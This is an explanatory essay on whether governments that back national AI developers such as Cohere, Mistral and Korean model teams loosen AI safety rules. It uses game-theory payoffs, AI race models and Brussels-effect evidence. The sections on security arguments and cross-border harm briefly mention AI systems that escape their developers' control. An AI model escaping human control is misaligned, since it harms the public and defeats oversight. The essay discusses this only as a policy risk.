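# Do national AI champions trigger a race to the bottom on safety standards?

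## What is a national AI champion, and what would count as a race to the bottom?

A national AI champion is an AI developer that its home government deliberately favours with money, computing power, contracts, protection or diplomatic support. The idea comes from older industrial policy, in which governments picked an airline or a carmaker and helped it compete abroad. In recent years, governments in Europe, North America, the Gulf and East Asia have applied it to companies that train large AI models. Many of these governments have also written AI safety standards, meaning binding or official rules on how companies build, test, release and monitor AI. A government may therefore regulate a company it is also trying to help, and critics fear it will put helping the company ahead of safety. In the worst case, each government loosens its rules because others have, until all of them have weaker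 rules than they would have chosen together. Economists and lawyers call this a race to the bottom. Others expect strict rules to spread instead, since companies that want to sell in a large, strict market have to meet its rules anyway.

Politicians openly use the word "champion". In 2025 Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion". Scott (2026) recalled the pledge in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* a year later, when the government put money behind it and policy specialists asked whether the government should be picking winners.

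### Forms of sponsorship

Sponsorship means any of these favours, whether or not the state owns shares in the company. It differs from ordinary policy in that the state selects which company to favour. A research tax credit open to every company is not sponsorship, and neither is a contract won in an open tender.

Buying shares is the most conspicuous form of government support. On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney committed Canada to investing up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, probably the largest federal stake ever in a single private technology company, by Scott's account. Cohere was seeking a total of C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*), so the full sum would buy Canada roughly 4 per cent of the company. The government will pay in stages. In return, Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to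 computing infrastructure in Canada, with the jobs due by 2030. It must also stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*). Only the last condition concerns safety, and it continues an existing collaboration without setting a standard for Cohere to meet.

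France holds its stake in Mistral, a Paris developer of openly downloadable models, through the public investment bank Bpifrance. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, and Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg as a new investor and Bpifrance as a returning one. One of the lead investors, the Scaleup Europe Fund, has EU backing, according to Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. Samsung and several private funds also took part, so governments contributed only some of the €3 billion. Bpifrance has also lent to Mistral, joining six other banks in March 2026 in an $830 million loan for a data centre near Paris, according to SiliconANGLE's *LLM developer Mistral AI raises $830M in debt financing* (2026).

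Grants and similar contributions fund a project without giving the government a stake in the company. The Government of Canada (2025) finalised one for Cohere on 20 March 2025, worth up to C$240 million, or about a third of a C$725 million computing project. The computers are to be housed in Cambridge, Ontario. The *Strategic Response Fund* statement from ISED, the federal industry department, explains that the American company CoreWeave builds and runs the centre there and that Cohere is its main tenant. Money for a domestic champion can therefore also benefit a foreign supplier.

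South Korea gives its developers computing power directly. In 2025 its science ministry began a contest among five teams to build home-grown general models. It cut two teams in January 2026, added a start-up called Motif Technologies, then cut Motif on 18 August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Each of the three remaining teams gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) puts the leasing cost at about 40 billion won a team, or 120 billion won in all. Services built on the domestic models are due to open on 15 December (The Korea Herald, 2026, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*), and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

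A second, much larger Korean programme is expected to start in March 2027. The state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in equity, about forty times the chip budget of the present round. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, breaks this down into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. Participating companies must match the state's money with private funds.

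Procurement is usually smaller. CanadaBuys' *PR22111* notice shows that the industry department awarded Cohere a software contract worth C$965,790 without competition, running for twelve months from 31 March 2026. Governments often buy software without competition, so the contract alone is weak evidence of favour. It is stronger evidence when the same government has also given the company a grant and bought its shares.

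A government can protect a firm by banning its foreign rivals, which costs the treasury nothing directly. China's internet filters block ChatGPT, so Chinese developers don't have to compete at home with their best-known American rival. A government can also shield a firm from domestic competition law on the ground that enforcement would help foreign rivals. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, described in 2023 how American firms and their lobbyists had used competition with China as an argument against antitrust bills. In one of its examples, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in his notes for a 2018 congressional hearing that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". President Biden rejected that reasoning in a 2021 order on competition. Meanwhile, Chinese authorities were tightening antitrust enforcement against two of their own champions,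 Alibaba and Tencent.

Diplomatic support is the hardest form to quantify. According to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron made Mistral the standard-bearer of French innovation at home and abroad. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, travelled to Germany to bring Canada into the Sovereign Technology Alliance, and that Cohere announced a merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha a few months later, on 24 April 2026. The merger suggests that a champion can have two home governments. In their announcement, Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the companies promised a "globally competitive AI champion" and €500 million of financing from the Schwarz Group, a German retailer. Cohere's shareholders were to hold 90 per cent of the merged company, according to a Handelsblatt report relayed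 by The Logic.

In the Gulf, AI companies are barely separate from the states that sponsor them. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created the AI company Humain in May 2025, and the chairman of G42, in the United Arab Emirates, is the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. Fortune (2026) counts the UAE, South Korea and Israel among the countries seeking "sovereign AI", meaning domestically controlled systems that offer an alternative to American and Chinese technology.

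### Few champions are at the frontier

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, and most state-backed developers outside the United States and China are some way behind that level. South Korea publishes enough data to measure its gap. The stated goal of its contest was 95 per cent of frontier performance. In August 2026 the best Korean entry, from Motif, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results, while the leading American models scored 61 to 63. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) calculated that meeting the goal would have required a score above 57. The ministry eliminated Motif. The three remaining teams scored 37, 35 and 31, by Han and Kim's figures, and advanced because expert and user ratings made up 60 of the 100 points. The ministry was choosing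 for usefulness at home as well as capability.

Money explains much of the gap. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told The Korea Times that South Korean developers received support equal to roughly 500 to 735 chips, while a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos would need about 10,000 newer-generation chips. In September, Landauro and Howcroft put the valuation of Europe's Mistral at about $24 billion, compared with $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI. Valuation gives some idea of what a company can raise and spend, though it does not measure capability.

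The gap matters because some safety rules apply only above a certain level of capability or training effort. A champion below that threshold gains nothing directly when its government relaxes those rules, and gains more from changes to rules that bind every developer. Anyone who claims that a government weakened frontier rules to help its champion therefore needs to show that the champion was subject to them.

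The United States differs on both counts, because its favoured companies are at the frontier and it has several of them. Brookings' *The global AI race*, a December 2024 commentary, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft together when it argued for light regulation to stay ahead of China. These companies have different interests. A testing requirement that one already meets voluntarily may burden another, so "the champion's interest" is harder to identify in the United States than in France or Canada. Strategic importance does not always bring favours either. In June 2026 the American government limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models, a decision that Landauro and Howcroft say strengthened Europe's wish for its own supplier. South Korea may be moving towards a single champion. Its vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, has spoken of replacing the contest between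 teams, and the ministry is considering whether to concentrate its limited chip budget on one entity, according to Money Today.

### Text, start date and enforcement

Suppose a law requires developers, from 1 January, to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release, and fines those that don't. The government can loosen the law by changing the testing requirement, the start date or the fine.

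A government can change the text of a safety rule to repeal a duty, make it voluntary or raise the threshold at which it applies. These changes leave a public record and normally help every company in the market, including foreign rivals.

A government can weaken a safety law without changing its requirements by delaying the date they take effect. Developers do not have to comply until then, and if the law exempts models already on sale, some developers will not have to comply afterwards either. When a law takes effect in stages, as the European Union's AI Act does, legislators can postpone one group of duties and leave the others in place.

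A government can also leave a law's text and start date unchanged but enforce it less, by hiring too few inspectors, reading the duty narrowly or declining to fine. South Korea's AI law, for example, took effect in January 2026 with a grace period on fines. An announced grace period is easy to find, but quiet inaction is harder to detect because an inspection that never happens produces no document. Counting a country's statutes won't reveal weak enforcement either. Weak enforcement can also benefit one company alone, so it suits a government that wants to help its champion but not the champion's competitors.

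### Four tests

When a country weakens its AI safety rules, the change counts as part of a race to the bottom only if the country made it to compete with others, countries are weakening their rules in response to one another, and they all end up worse off as a result.

A change weakens safety rules if they protect people less than they would have without it. Judging this means considering the rules' text, effective date and enforcement together. Their length is a poor guide, because a legislature can cut duplicate paperwork without reducing protection.

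The motive must be a rival government's rules or a champion's interests, and either can be present without the other. A country with no AI developer of its own might relax its rules to attract foreign laboratories, and a minister might go easy on a state-owned firm without considering other countries' rules. Much of the older evidence, from company law and environmental law, concerns only the first situation, so it cannot settle what effect a government's stake in one company has. Good evidence of motive includes lobbying records, internal papers, timing and a close match between the change and what the champion asked for. Public statements are weaker evidence because a government can cite foreign competition to justify deregulation it wanted anyway. Officials may also be responding to lax rules abroad that do not exist. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 US Chamber of Commerce argument that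 a proposed federal privacy law could handicap American firms in the race with China, and observes that China was by then building up its own body of data protection law.

A race to the bottom requires governments to loosen their safety rules because another government did, so one government loosening its rules alone doesn't count, whether or not its decision was wise. Several governments that relax their rules in the same year may instead all be reacting to a slow economy, the same lobbyists or a shared technical problem.

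A race to the bottom is harmful when it leaves all the governments in it worse off. Imagine two governments that each value strict rules on both sides at 3 and lax rules on both sides at 2. Each values being the only lax one at 4, because developers move there, and being the only strict one at 1. Each does better by loosening its rules whatever the other does, so both end up at 2, when an agreement to stay strict would have given them 3. Nobody can observe these values directly, and people disagree deeply about them. A Brookings commentary repeated estimates that the EU's AI Act would cost each company about €400,000 and cut AI investment in Europe by a fifth over five years. Someone who accepts those figures and thinks the dangers of AI are small will see governments copying one another's deregulation as an improvement. But the commentary's view that the dangers are small rested partly on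 signs that larger models were bringing diminishing returns, which AI progress since 2024 has not borne out.

In an invented example, Norland passes a law requiring outside auditors to examine every general-purpose model before release, starting in January. The state owns a tenth of the country's only developer. In October the committee writing the audit standard reports that it needs another year, and no auditor can yet qualify, so parliament postpones the requirement by twelve months. This weakens the rules, because companies may release models without an audit for a year, but it doesn't count as a race to the bottom. The motive test fails because no neighbour had changed its rules, and the developer had lobbied against the delay because it hoped to show an audit certificate to customers abroad. Neighbouring Sudland keeps its own start date, so nobody has followed. If the two governments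 had negotiated a common date, they would also have waited for the standard, since an audit with no agreed method protects few people. A newspaper could truthfully report that Norland had delayed an AI safety law while holding shares in an AI company, but the report would mislead readers.

A country can repeal a safety rule without lowering its safety standards. If Norland abolished a duty to file safety reports because a new treaty required all its members to file the same reports with a shared office, its domestic law would be weaker, but the treaty would still require the same reports.

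Small changes to the facts can change the verdict. Suppose the standard was ready on time, and the developer asked for the delay because it expected to fail the audit. The delay now meets the motive test, but it is favouritism by one government, not yet a race. If Sudland then postpones its own audits, and its ministers privately admit that they would have kept them if Norland had kept its own, the two countries are in a race. Whether the race has left them worse off still depends on how many dangerous models the audits would have caught, and at what cost.

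## Why might backing a developer lead a government to loosen its rules?

A government choosing between strict and lax rules has to consider what it would gain by being the only lax one. Suppose again that there are two invented countries, Norland and Sudland, but that neither has a state-backed developer. If both have strict AI rules, each government values the outcome at 5. A government that is lax alone spares its companies some costs but suffers more accidents, and gets 4. Its strict neighbour gets 2, because it pays for its own precautions and still suffers from accidents that cross the border. If both are lax, each gets 3.

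Both governments can keep strict rules under these payoffs if they trust each other enough. Norland does best by copying Sudland, since being strict gives it 5 rather than 4 when Sudland is strict, and being lax gives it 3 rather than 2 when Sudland is lax. If Norland thinks Sudland will stay strict with probability p, strict rules are worth 5p + 2(1 − p) to Norland and lax rules are worth 4p + 3(1 − p), so Norland stays strict whenever p is above one half.

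If each country has a national champion and only one government is lax, the champion in the lax country can release models sooner and takes business worth 2 from its rival.

| Norland's rules | Sudland's rules | Payoffs without champions (Norland, Sudland) | Payoffs with champions (Norland, Sudland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Lax | Strict | 4, 2 | 6, 0 |
| Strict | Lax | 2, 4 | 0, 6 |
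| Lax | Lax | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Norland now does better with lax rules whatever Sudland does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if Sudland is strict, and 3 instead of 0 if Sudland is lax. Sudland is in the same position, so both loosen their rules and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by staying strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When only one country is lax, the champions move value from the strict country to the lax one without changing their combined payoff, which is 6 in both versions.

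The outcome depends on how much a champion takes. If it takes t instead of 2, the only lax government gets a payoff of 4 + t, and strictness collapses once t passes 1. Below that, strictness can survive, but it requires more trust as t rises, because Norland stays strict only if p is above (1 + t)/2. At t = 0.5, Norland has to be more than 75 per cent sure that Sudland will stay strict.

A single champion can be enough to make both countries loosen their rules. Suppose only Norland has a champion, which wins its extra business from companies in third countries. Norland still prefers lax rules whatever Sudland does. Sudland has no developer to protect, but it loosens too, because once Norland is lax, Sudland's payoff is 3 with lax rules and 2 with strict ones.

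### Why a government counts its champion's gains as its own

A developer's profits go first to its shareholders, so those two points affect a government's choice only if it has a reason to care about them. Owning shares is the obvious reason, though a small holding gives a weak motive. If a safety rule cut Cohere's value by a tenth, Canada would lose about C$160 million on paper from its planned C$1.6 billion stake, a small sum for a federal government. A Gulf state that owns most of its national developer would bear most of any such loss.

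Prestige can matter more than money. A minister who has publicly promised to build a champion will look foolish if it fails, and may loosen rules to help it succeed. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) describes a similar incentive among American states competing for factories. A governor can take credit for a new plant before the next election, while the pollution builds up over years and may drift into another state. AI developers' funding rounds and product launches also make news immediately, while voters never see the accident that a safety rule prevented. But a government that has publicly backed a company is also embarrassed when that company's model does harm, so prestige sometimes favours caution.

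A public body with a dual mandate must both promote an industry and police its safety, as American nuclear and aviation authorities once had to. If a ministry had to report to parliament every year on its country's AI models and their safety, it could count the models but not the accidents its rules had prevented. Its staff would have more to show for promoting the industry than for policing it, so the ministry might become lenient without anyone asking it to.

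Developers ask for looser rules, and government backing gives them more chances to do so. Swire, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, explained why industry usually out-lobbies the public on environmental rules. The costs fall early and in cash on a few companies that know what they will pay, while the benefits come later and are spread across many people, most of whom never learn that a rule protected them. Companies also bargain with better information than officials have. They refuse demands that are too strict but accept ones that are too lenient, so the officials' uncorrected mistakes tend to be lenient. A government that pays a champion in stages or owns shares in it has to meet it regularly, while the people a safety rule would protect have no such meetings.

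A developer's access to government does not always lead to looser rules. Revesz (1997) noted in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* that regulated companies sometimes want strict rules to keep competitors out. Government backing can also remove a company's best threat, which is to move abroad. Cohere, for example, has to keep its headquarters in Canada in return for the government's money.

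### The claim that rules cost a security lead

Even a government that doesn't care about a developer's profits may loosen its rules if it believes that national security depends on that developer staying ahead. Companies encourage this belief. In 2025, when the White House asked for advice on an AI plan, OpenAI argued that state laws could weaken American competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes both companies, along with American and Chinese officials who describe AI as a contest between their countries. Abiri calls the resulting policy of winning first and regulating afterwards the "Regulation Sacrifice", argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and rejects all three.

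The policy depends on a burst of speed bringing a lasting lead. Abiri disputes this with figures from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity. Published research, leaked models and researchers changing jobs all spread know-how quickly. The benchmark figures exaggerate the convergence somewhat, since gaps on an older test shrink automatically as every model nears full marks. A lead of a few months could also matter a great deal if the leader used its AI to speed up its own research. Abiri considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this argument and replies with the history of early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology,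 but none of those technologies could help design its own successor.

The policy also assumes that safety rules slow developers enough to matter. Abiri's counter-examples include the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme that cut the time to authorise new products by 40 per cent, and the American drug regulator, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms. These cases show that well-run regulators are faster than badly run ones, but not that review takes no time. Abiri also reports that China held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months during a compulsory security assessment. This is good evidence that Chinese developers do face rules, but also that checks before release can cause real delay.

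Finally, the policy assumes that developing advanced AI first makes a country safer even without safeguards. Abiri argues that lax rules themselves create the risk of cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, help with biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody controls. A rushed model would also probably spread to other countries, so the leading country would have given up its rules without keeping the capability from its rivals. Meta's LLaMA model, for example, leaked in March 2023, and developers soon built many others from it.

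If Abiri is right, the champion's gain of 2 in the game is small or short-lived, and governments are playing the version in which strictness can last. That is a good argument against loosening now in the hope of tightening later, but it is weaker for a government that expects to be the only strict one. If rivals will match its developers within months, its own rules can do little about the models those rivals build. Like the strict country in the game, it bears the burden of precautions and still suffers from its neighbour's accidents. Abiri therefore wants both domestic rules and limits that countries can verify in one another.

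As Swire pointed out, officials who wrongly believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma may loosen their rules just the same.

### Races between developers

The payoffs in the game are invented, but several researchers have derived payoffs from assumptions about how a technology race works. The players in their models are developers, which choose how careful to be without any regulator. If a government and its champion are treated as one player, the developer's precautions represent the government's rules.

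*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The "enmity" e runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

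If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster at full enmity is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five, while two teams at half that enmity take no risks.

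In the example with two hostile teams, knowing capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent, whether each team learns only its own or both are public. When both are public, the leader wins, but with safety of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The increase in risk depends heavily on the set-up. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which making capabilities public usually lowers the risk.

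Sponsorship could change several of these quantities. A government that treats a foreign company's success as a national defeat raises e. Creating a new national developer raises n, and a merger such as Cohere's with Aleph Alpha lowers it. Helping a developer that is behind shrinks Δ. At full enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.6 runs a 40 per cent chance of disaster. A subsidy to the runner-up that halves this lead raises the chance to 70 per cent.

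*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines how the length of the race matters. In its model, developers work through a series of rounds, earning a little in each and a large prize at the end. Careful developers pay for precautions and work at speed 1. Reckless ones skip them and work at a faster speed v, but lose everything with probability q. Developers meet in pairs, and over time they copy whichever behaviour earns more.

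When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. Two reckless developers earn it v times faster than two careful ones but lose it with probability q, so both would be better off careful if q is above 1 − 1/v. But a reckless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize, so care spreads only if q is above 1 − 1/(3v). If recklessness makes work 50 per cent faster, those thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When q is between the two, developers become reckless although all of them would do better if all were careful, and a rule that enforces care helps everyone in the race. Han and colleagues find that below 33 per cent such a rule only slows useful work. Adding developers widens the range in which recklessness spreads against the common interest.

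When the prize is far off, steady income from each round matters more, and careful developers usually do better. Some may then be more cautious than is best for the group, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk where setbacks are unlikely. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, and when they let a setback spread, it reaches only other developers. Their case for encouraging risk therefore does not cover accidents that hurt the public.

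A government that backs a developer can increase the prize for winning by offering large contracts and national honours to whoever comes first. Its officials can also make developers think the race will be shorter by announcing that victory is near. Han and colleagues thought such rhetoric could strongly affect how developers behave.

### What a subsidy to one developer does

Jensen and colleagues model an AI race that includes a sponsor. Their model is the most direct test of whether backing a developer raises the danger, although it contains no safety rules for the sponsor to loosen. They start from researcher Paul Christiano's idea of a "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying a safe AI system instead of an equally capable unsafe one.

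Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Performance P grows as a power β of the computing used for it. The odds of avoiding a disaster grow as a power α of the computing used for safety, but are divided by P raised to the power θ, so a large θ means a high safety tax. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The sponsor can change only the price that each developer pays for computing.

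Cheaper computing for everyone makes identical developers less safe if θ is greater than α/β. Doubling spending on both safety and performance multiplies a developer's odds of safety by 2 to the power α − θβ. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, that factor is about 0.84, because performance grows faster than the developer's ability to make it safe. With θ at 0.5, the factor is about 1.19, so cheaper computing makes developers safer.

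Subsidising a single developer has a different effect, which depends on the size of the subsidy. As the price that developer pays for computing falls towards zero, the chance of avoiding disaster rises towards 100 per cent. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it stops hurrying and spends its cheap computing on safety. Unless the safety tax is low, a smaller subsidy makes disaster more likely, because the developer gains enough to race harder but not enough to end the race. The benefit of a very large subsidy also depends on the prize being fixed. If a more capable model is worth more to its owner even without competitors, the developer has reason to keep improving performance, and the chance of disaster need not fall to zero.

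The effect of an ordinary-sized subsidy on safety depends on which developer receives it. Jensen and colleagues compared two developers, one twice as productive as the other at turning computing into performance, and halved the price of computing for one or both. When the safety tax was moderately high, subsidising only the stronger developer was the safest policy. When it was very high, no subsidy was safest, and subsidising the weaker developer was worse than subsidising the stronger one. When it was low, the ranking could reverse, because a weak developer that fell further behind would cut corners to keep up.

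Backing the more cautious developer does not always make a race safer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a developer that thinks safety is hard to achieve works better than subsidising one that thinks it is very easy, as long as their beliefs differ greatly. When the difference is modest, the subsidy can backfire because the less worried rival cuts corners to stay in the race, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for it.

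Jensen and colleagues did not prove these results. They solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and kept the patterns that held in all of them. Even so, the results offer a sponsor little reassurance. Most champions outside the United States and China are behind the frontier, where a moderate subsidy does the most harm if the safety tax is high. The model also has only one sponsor, whereas several governments are now subsidising computing at once. If each country makes computing cheaper for its own developer, no developer gets far enough ahead to stop racing, and the effect becomes closer to that of making computing cheaper for everyone.

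### The case that competition is harmless

Revesz, a law professor at New York University, doubted that competition between governments loosens their rules too far. He wrote about American states that relax pollution rules to attract factories. He compared these states to sellers of the right to locate within their borders, and saw no general reason why competition among sellers should be bad in this market when it is good in most others.

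*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) models local governments that each set a tax on investment and a standard for environmental quality. A laxer standard attracts more investment, which raises wages. Each government loosens its standard until the harm to residents from a little more pollution would equal the benefit of the extra wages, and it sets the tax just high enough to pay for the services that companies use. Because the same residents in the model receive the wages and breathe the air, each government makes the best choice for its own people, and the result is best for everyone. Competition may therefore lead to laxer rules without causing a harmful race to the bottom.

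Revesz accepted that governments reacting to one another could end up with rules that are too weak. But he thought rules that are too strict were equally plausible, so he saw no case for a national minimum standard on every subject. For example, a company with market power can extract a lax rule from a state, and a state with market power can impose an overly strict one.

The argument works fairly well for AI harms that stay within one country. If Norland lets its hospitals use a diagnostic model after lighter testing, Norland's patients get quicker access and suffer from any mistakes, so Sudland has little reason to object. The argument fails for harms that cross borders, because some of the harm falls outside the country that chose the rule. Suppose a lax rule is worth 10 to Norland and causes expected harm of 30 around the world, 6 of it in Norland. Norland gains 4 by adopting the rule,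 but the world as a whole loses 20. A leaked model that helps people make weapons, or one that escapes its developer's control, could cause harm across borders.

Revesz agreed that cross-border harm is a sound reason for central rules when states cannot negotiate a solution, according to the summary of his *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*. He thought states were unlikely to reach such agreements on air pollution, because they have no agreed starting point on who may pollute whom and no accepted way to trace the damage to its source. Governments negotiating over AI have the same two problems, and there is no federal government above them to set central rules.

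Two other assumptions of the model fit national champions badly. The first is that governments don't tax investment at more than the break-even rate. Oates and Schwab found that a higher rate distorts a government's environmental choices as well as its budget. Each new investment then brings in extra revenue, which is a reason to accept more pollution than residents would like. Shares in a developer give a government a similar interest in its growth. The second assumption is that no government's choice affects another's. Saleska and Engel (1998), in *Facts Are Stubborn Things*, objected that Revesz had assumed an ideally competitive market, although economists developed game theory for markets with few participants, where each has to guess how the others will respond. Only a handful of governments have developers near the AI frontier, and they watch one another closely.

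Even if governments agreed on common safety rules, they would still face Revesz's objection that states which can no longer compete over pollution rules will compete over something else, such as taxes or other regulations. Governments bound by a treaty on testing AI models could still try to outdo one another by offering cheaper computing, larger contracts or weaker rules on subjects the treaty left out.

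## Why might a government export strict standards instead?

In the game between Norland and Sudland, a developer in the lax country releases its models sooner and takes business from its rival. But some of its customers may live in the strict country, whose government can block models that break its rules. The developer then has to comply or lose those customers, and it will usually comply if the strict country's market is big enough. It may also find it simpler to sell the strict version everywhere, which would protect people in countries that never adopted the rules.

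In *Trading Up* (1995), Vogel argued that freer trade often strengthens health, safety and environmental standards. He called this the California effect, after the state whose strict car emission rules influenced other places. Most writers now use the term to describe companies selling one strict version of a product because making two would cost more. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) points out that Vogel's own account was more political. Companies that already had to meet strict rules in one place lobbied for similar rules elsewhere, which made it easier for politicians there to tighten theirs.

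Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, applied the idea to the European Union. In a shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford calls the effect "de facto" when companies choose to apply EU rules outside the EU, and "de jure" when other governments copy those rules. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because an exporter that has paid to meet EU rules competes at home with companies that haven't, and so has a reason to ask its own government to impose the same rules on everyone. The de facto effect alone is not a race to the top, because no other government has responded. Bradford describes it as one jurisdiction overriding the others.

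### Bradford's five conditions

A foreign company will pay to meet a country's rules only if the market there is large compared with what the company can sell elsewhere. The EU, with about 500 million consumers in 2014, is hard for most exporters to replace. But EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little influence on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe. Korean and Japanese carmakers, which had many European customers, adapted.

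A government with a big market also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials who can write workable rules and the power to fine companies or shut them out. Bradford expected fast-growing Asian economies to take some time to build that capacity.

The government must also want stricter rules than anyone else's, since a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others too. Until the 1980s, the United States had the strictest consumer and environmental rules, and European companies adapted to them. Sometimes one country is strictest on testing and another on labelling, so a company that sells a single version in both has to meet a higher overall standard than either government set.

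Strict rules work best on people and businesses that can't easily leave. European consumers stay in Europe whatever rules govern their food, but a bank can move its trading elsewhere if the EU taxes it too heavily. An AI developer can move its researchers and computers but not its European customers, so a rule about the models it sells in Europe is harder to escape than a rule about its laboratories there.

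The last condition is that selling different versions of the product in different markets is expensive or impossible. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company. American authorities had cleared the deal, but two companies can't merge on one continent and stay separate on another. DVDs were easy to vary by region, because region codes let film distributors choose the content and release date for each part of the world. Working conditions are also easy to vary, since a company can follow European rules on holidays for its European staff and give its other staff less.

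### One developer's choice

Suppose Norland requires safety tests on every model sold there, and a foreign developer earns 30 from its Norland customers. Meeting the requirement costs 15, and keeping a separate, untested version for the rest of the world costs another 10. Selling the strict version everywhere avoids the extra 10 but loses 3 in other markets, because the strict version comes out later and refuses more requests.

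| Situation | Strict version everywhere | Two versions | Leave Norland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs 15, loss elsewhere is 3 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Compliance costs 15, loss elsewhere is 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Compliance costs 35, loss elsewhere is 3 | −8 | −15 | 0 |

In the first situation, the developer does best by selling the strict version everywhere, so Norland's rule spreads. If customers elsewhere dislike the strict version enough to raise the loss to 12, the developer sells two versions and the rule affects only Norland. If compliance costs more than Norland's customers bring in, the developer stops selling there.

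The cost of compliance affects whether the developer stays in Norland, but not whether it makes one version or two, because it pays that cost either way. Norland's customers bring in 30 and the developer loses 3 elsewhere, so it leaves once compliance costs more than 27. A smaller market can also make it leave. If Norland's customers brought in only 10, the developer would leave even at the original cost of 15.

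Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, separate one-off costs from those that grow with the number of users. A developer that has tested a model once pays little more to sell it in ten other countries. Human supervision costs more as users increase, because a company needs more staff. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators by one 2021 estimate. A duty to test a model is therefore more likely to spread than a duty to have people supervise its use.

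Strict rules that spread in this way don't always make people better off. Frankenreiter imagines a company that makes plastic widgets for two countries. One country bans plastic, and the company switches to more expensive steel widgets in both, even though customers in the other country would prefer the cheaper plastic ones. The same could happen with an AI product whose faults harm only its users. This matters less when the harm crosses borders, because a country that makes a dangerous model safer also protects its neighbours.

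### How far Europe's data law spread

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people in the EU rights over their personal data, such as the right to have a company erase it. Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for users worldwide, and many commentators took this as evidence of a Brussels effect.

To check whether other companies had done the same, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites, about half of them popular American ones, over two years. Many American sites changed their policies when the GDPR took effect, but only a small minority adopted compliant policies worldwide. Amazon changed the policy on its European sites and left the American one alone. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, did much the same. Pinterest used one policy for everyone, but it reserved certain rights for Europeans. In a summary for ProMarket,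 Frankenreiter called the decisions by Google and Facebook outliers.

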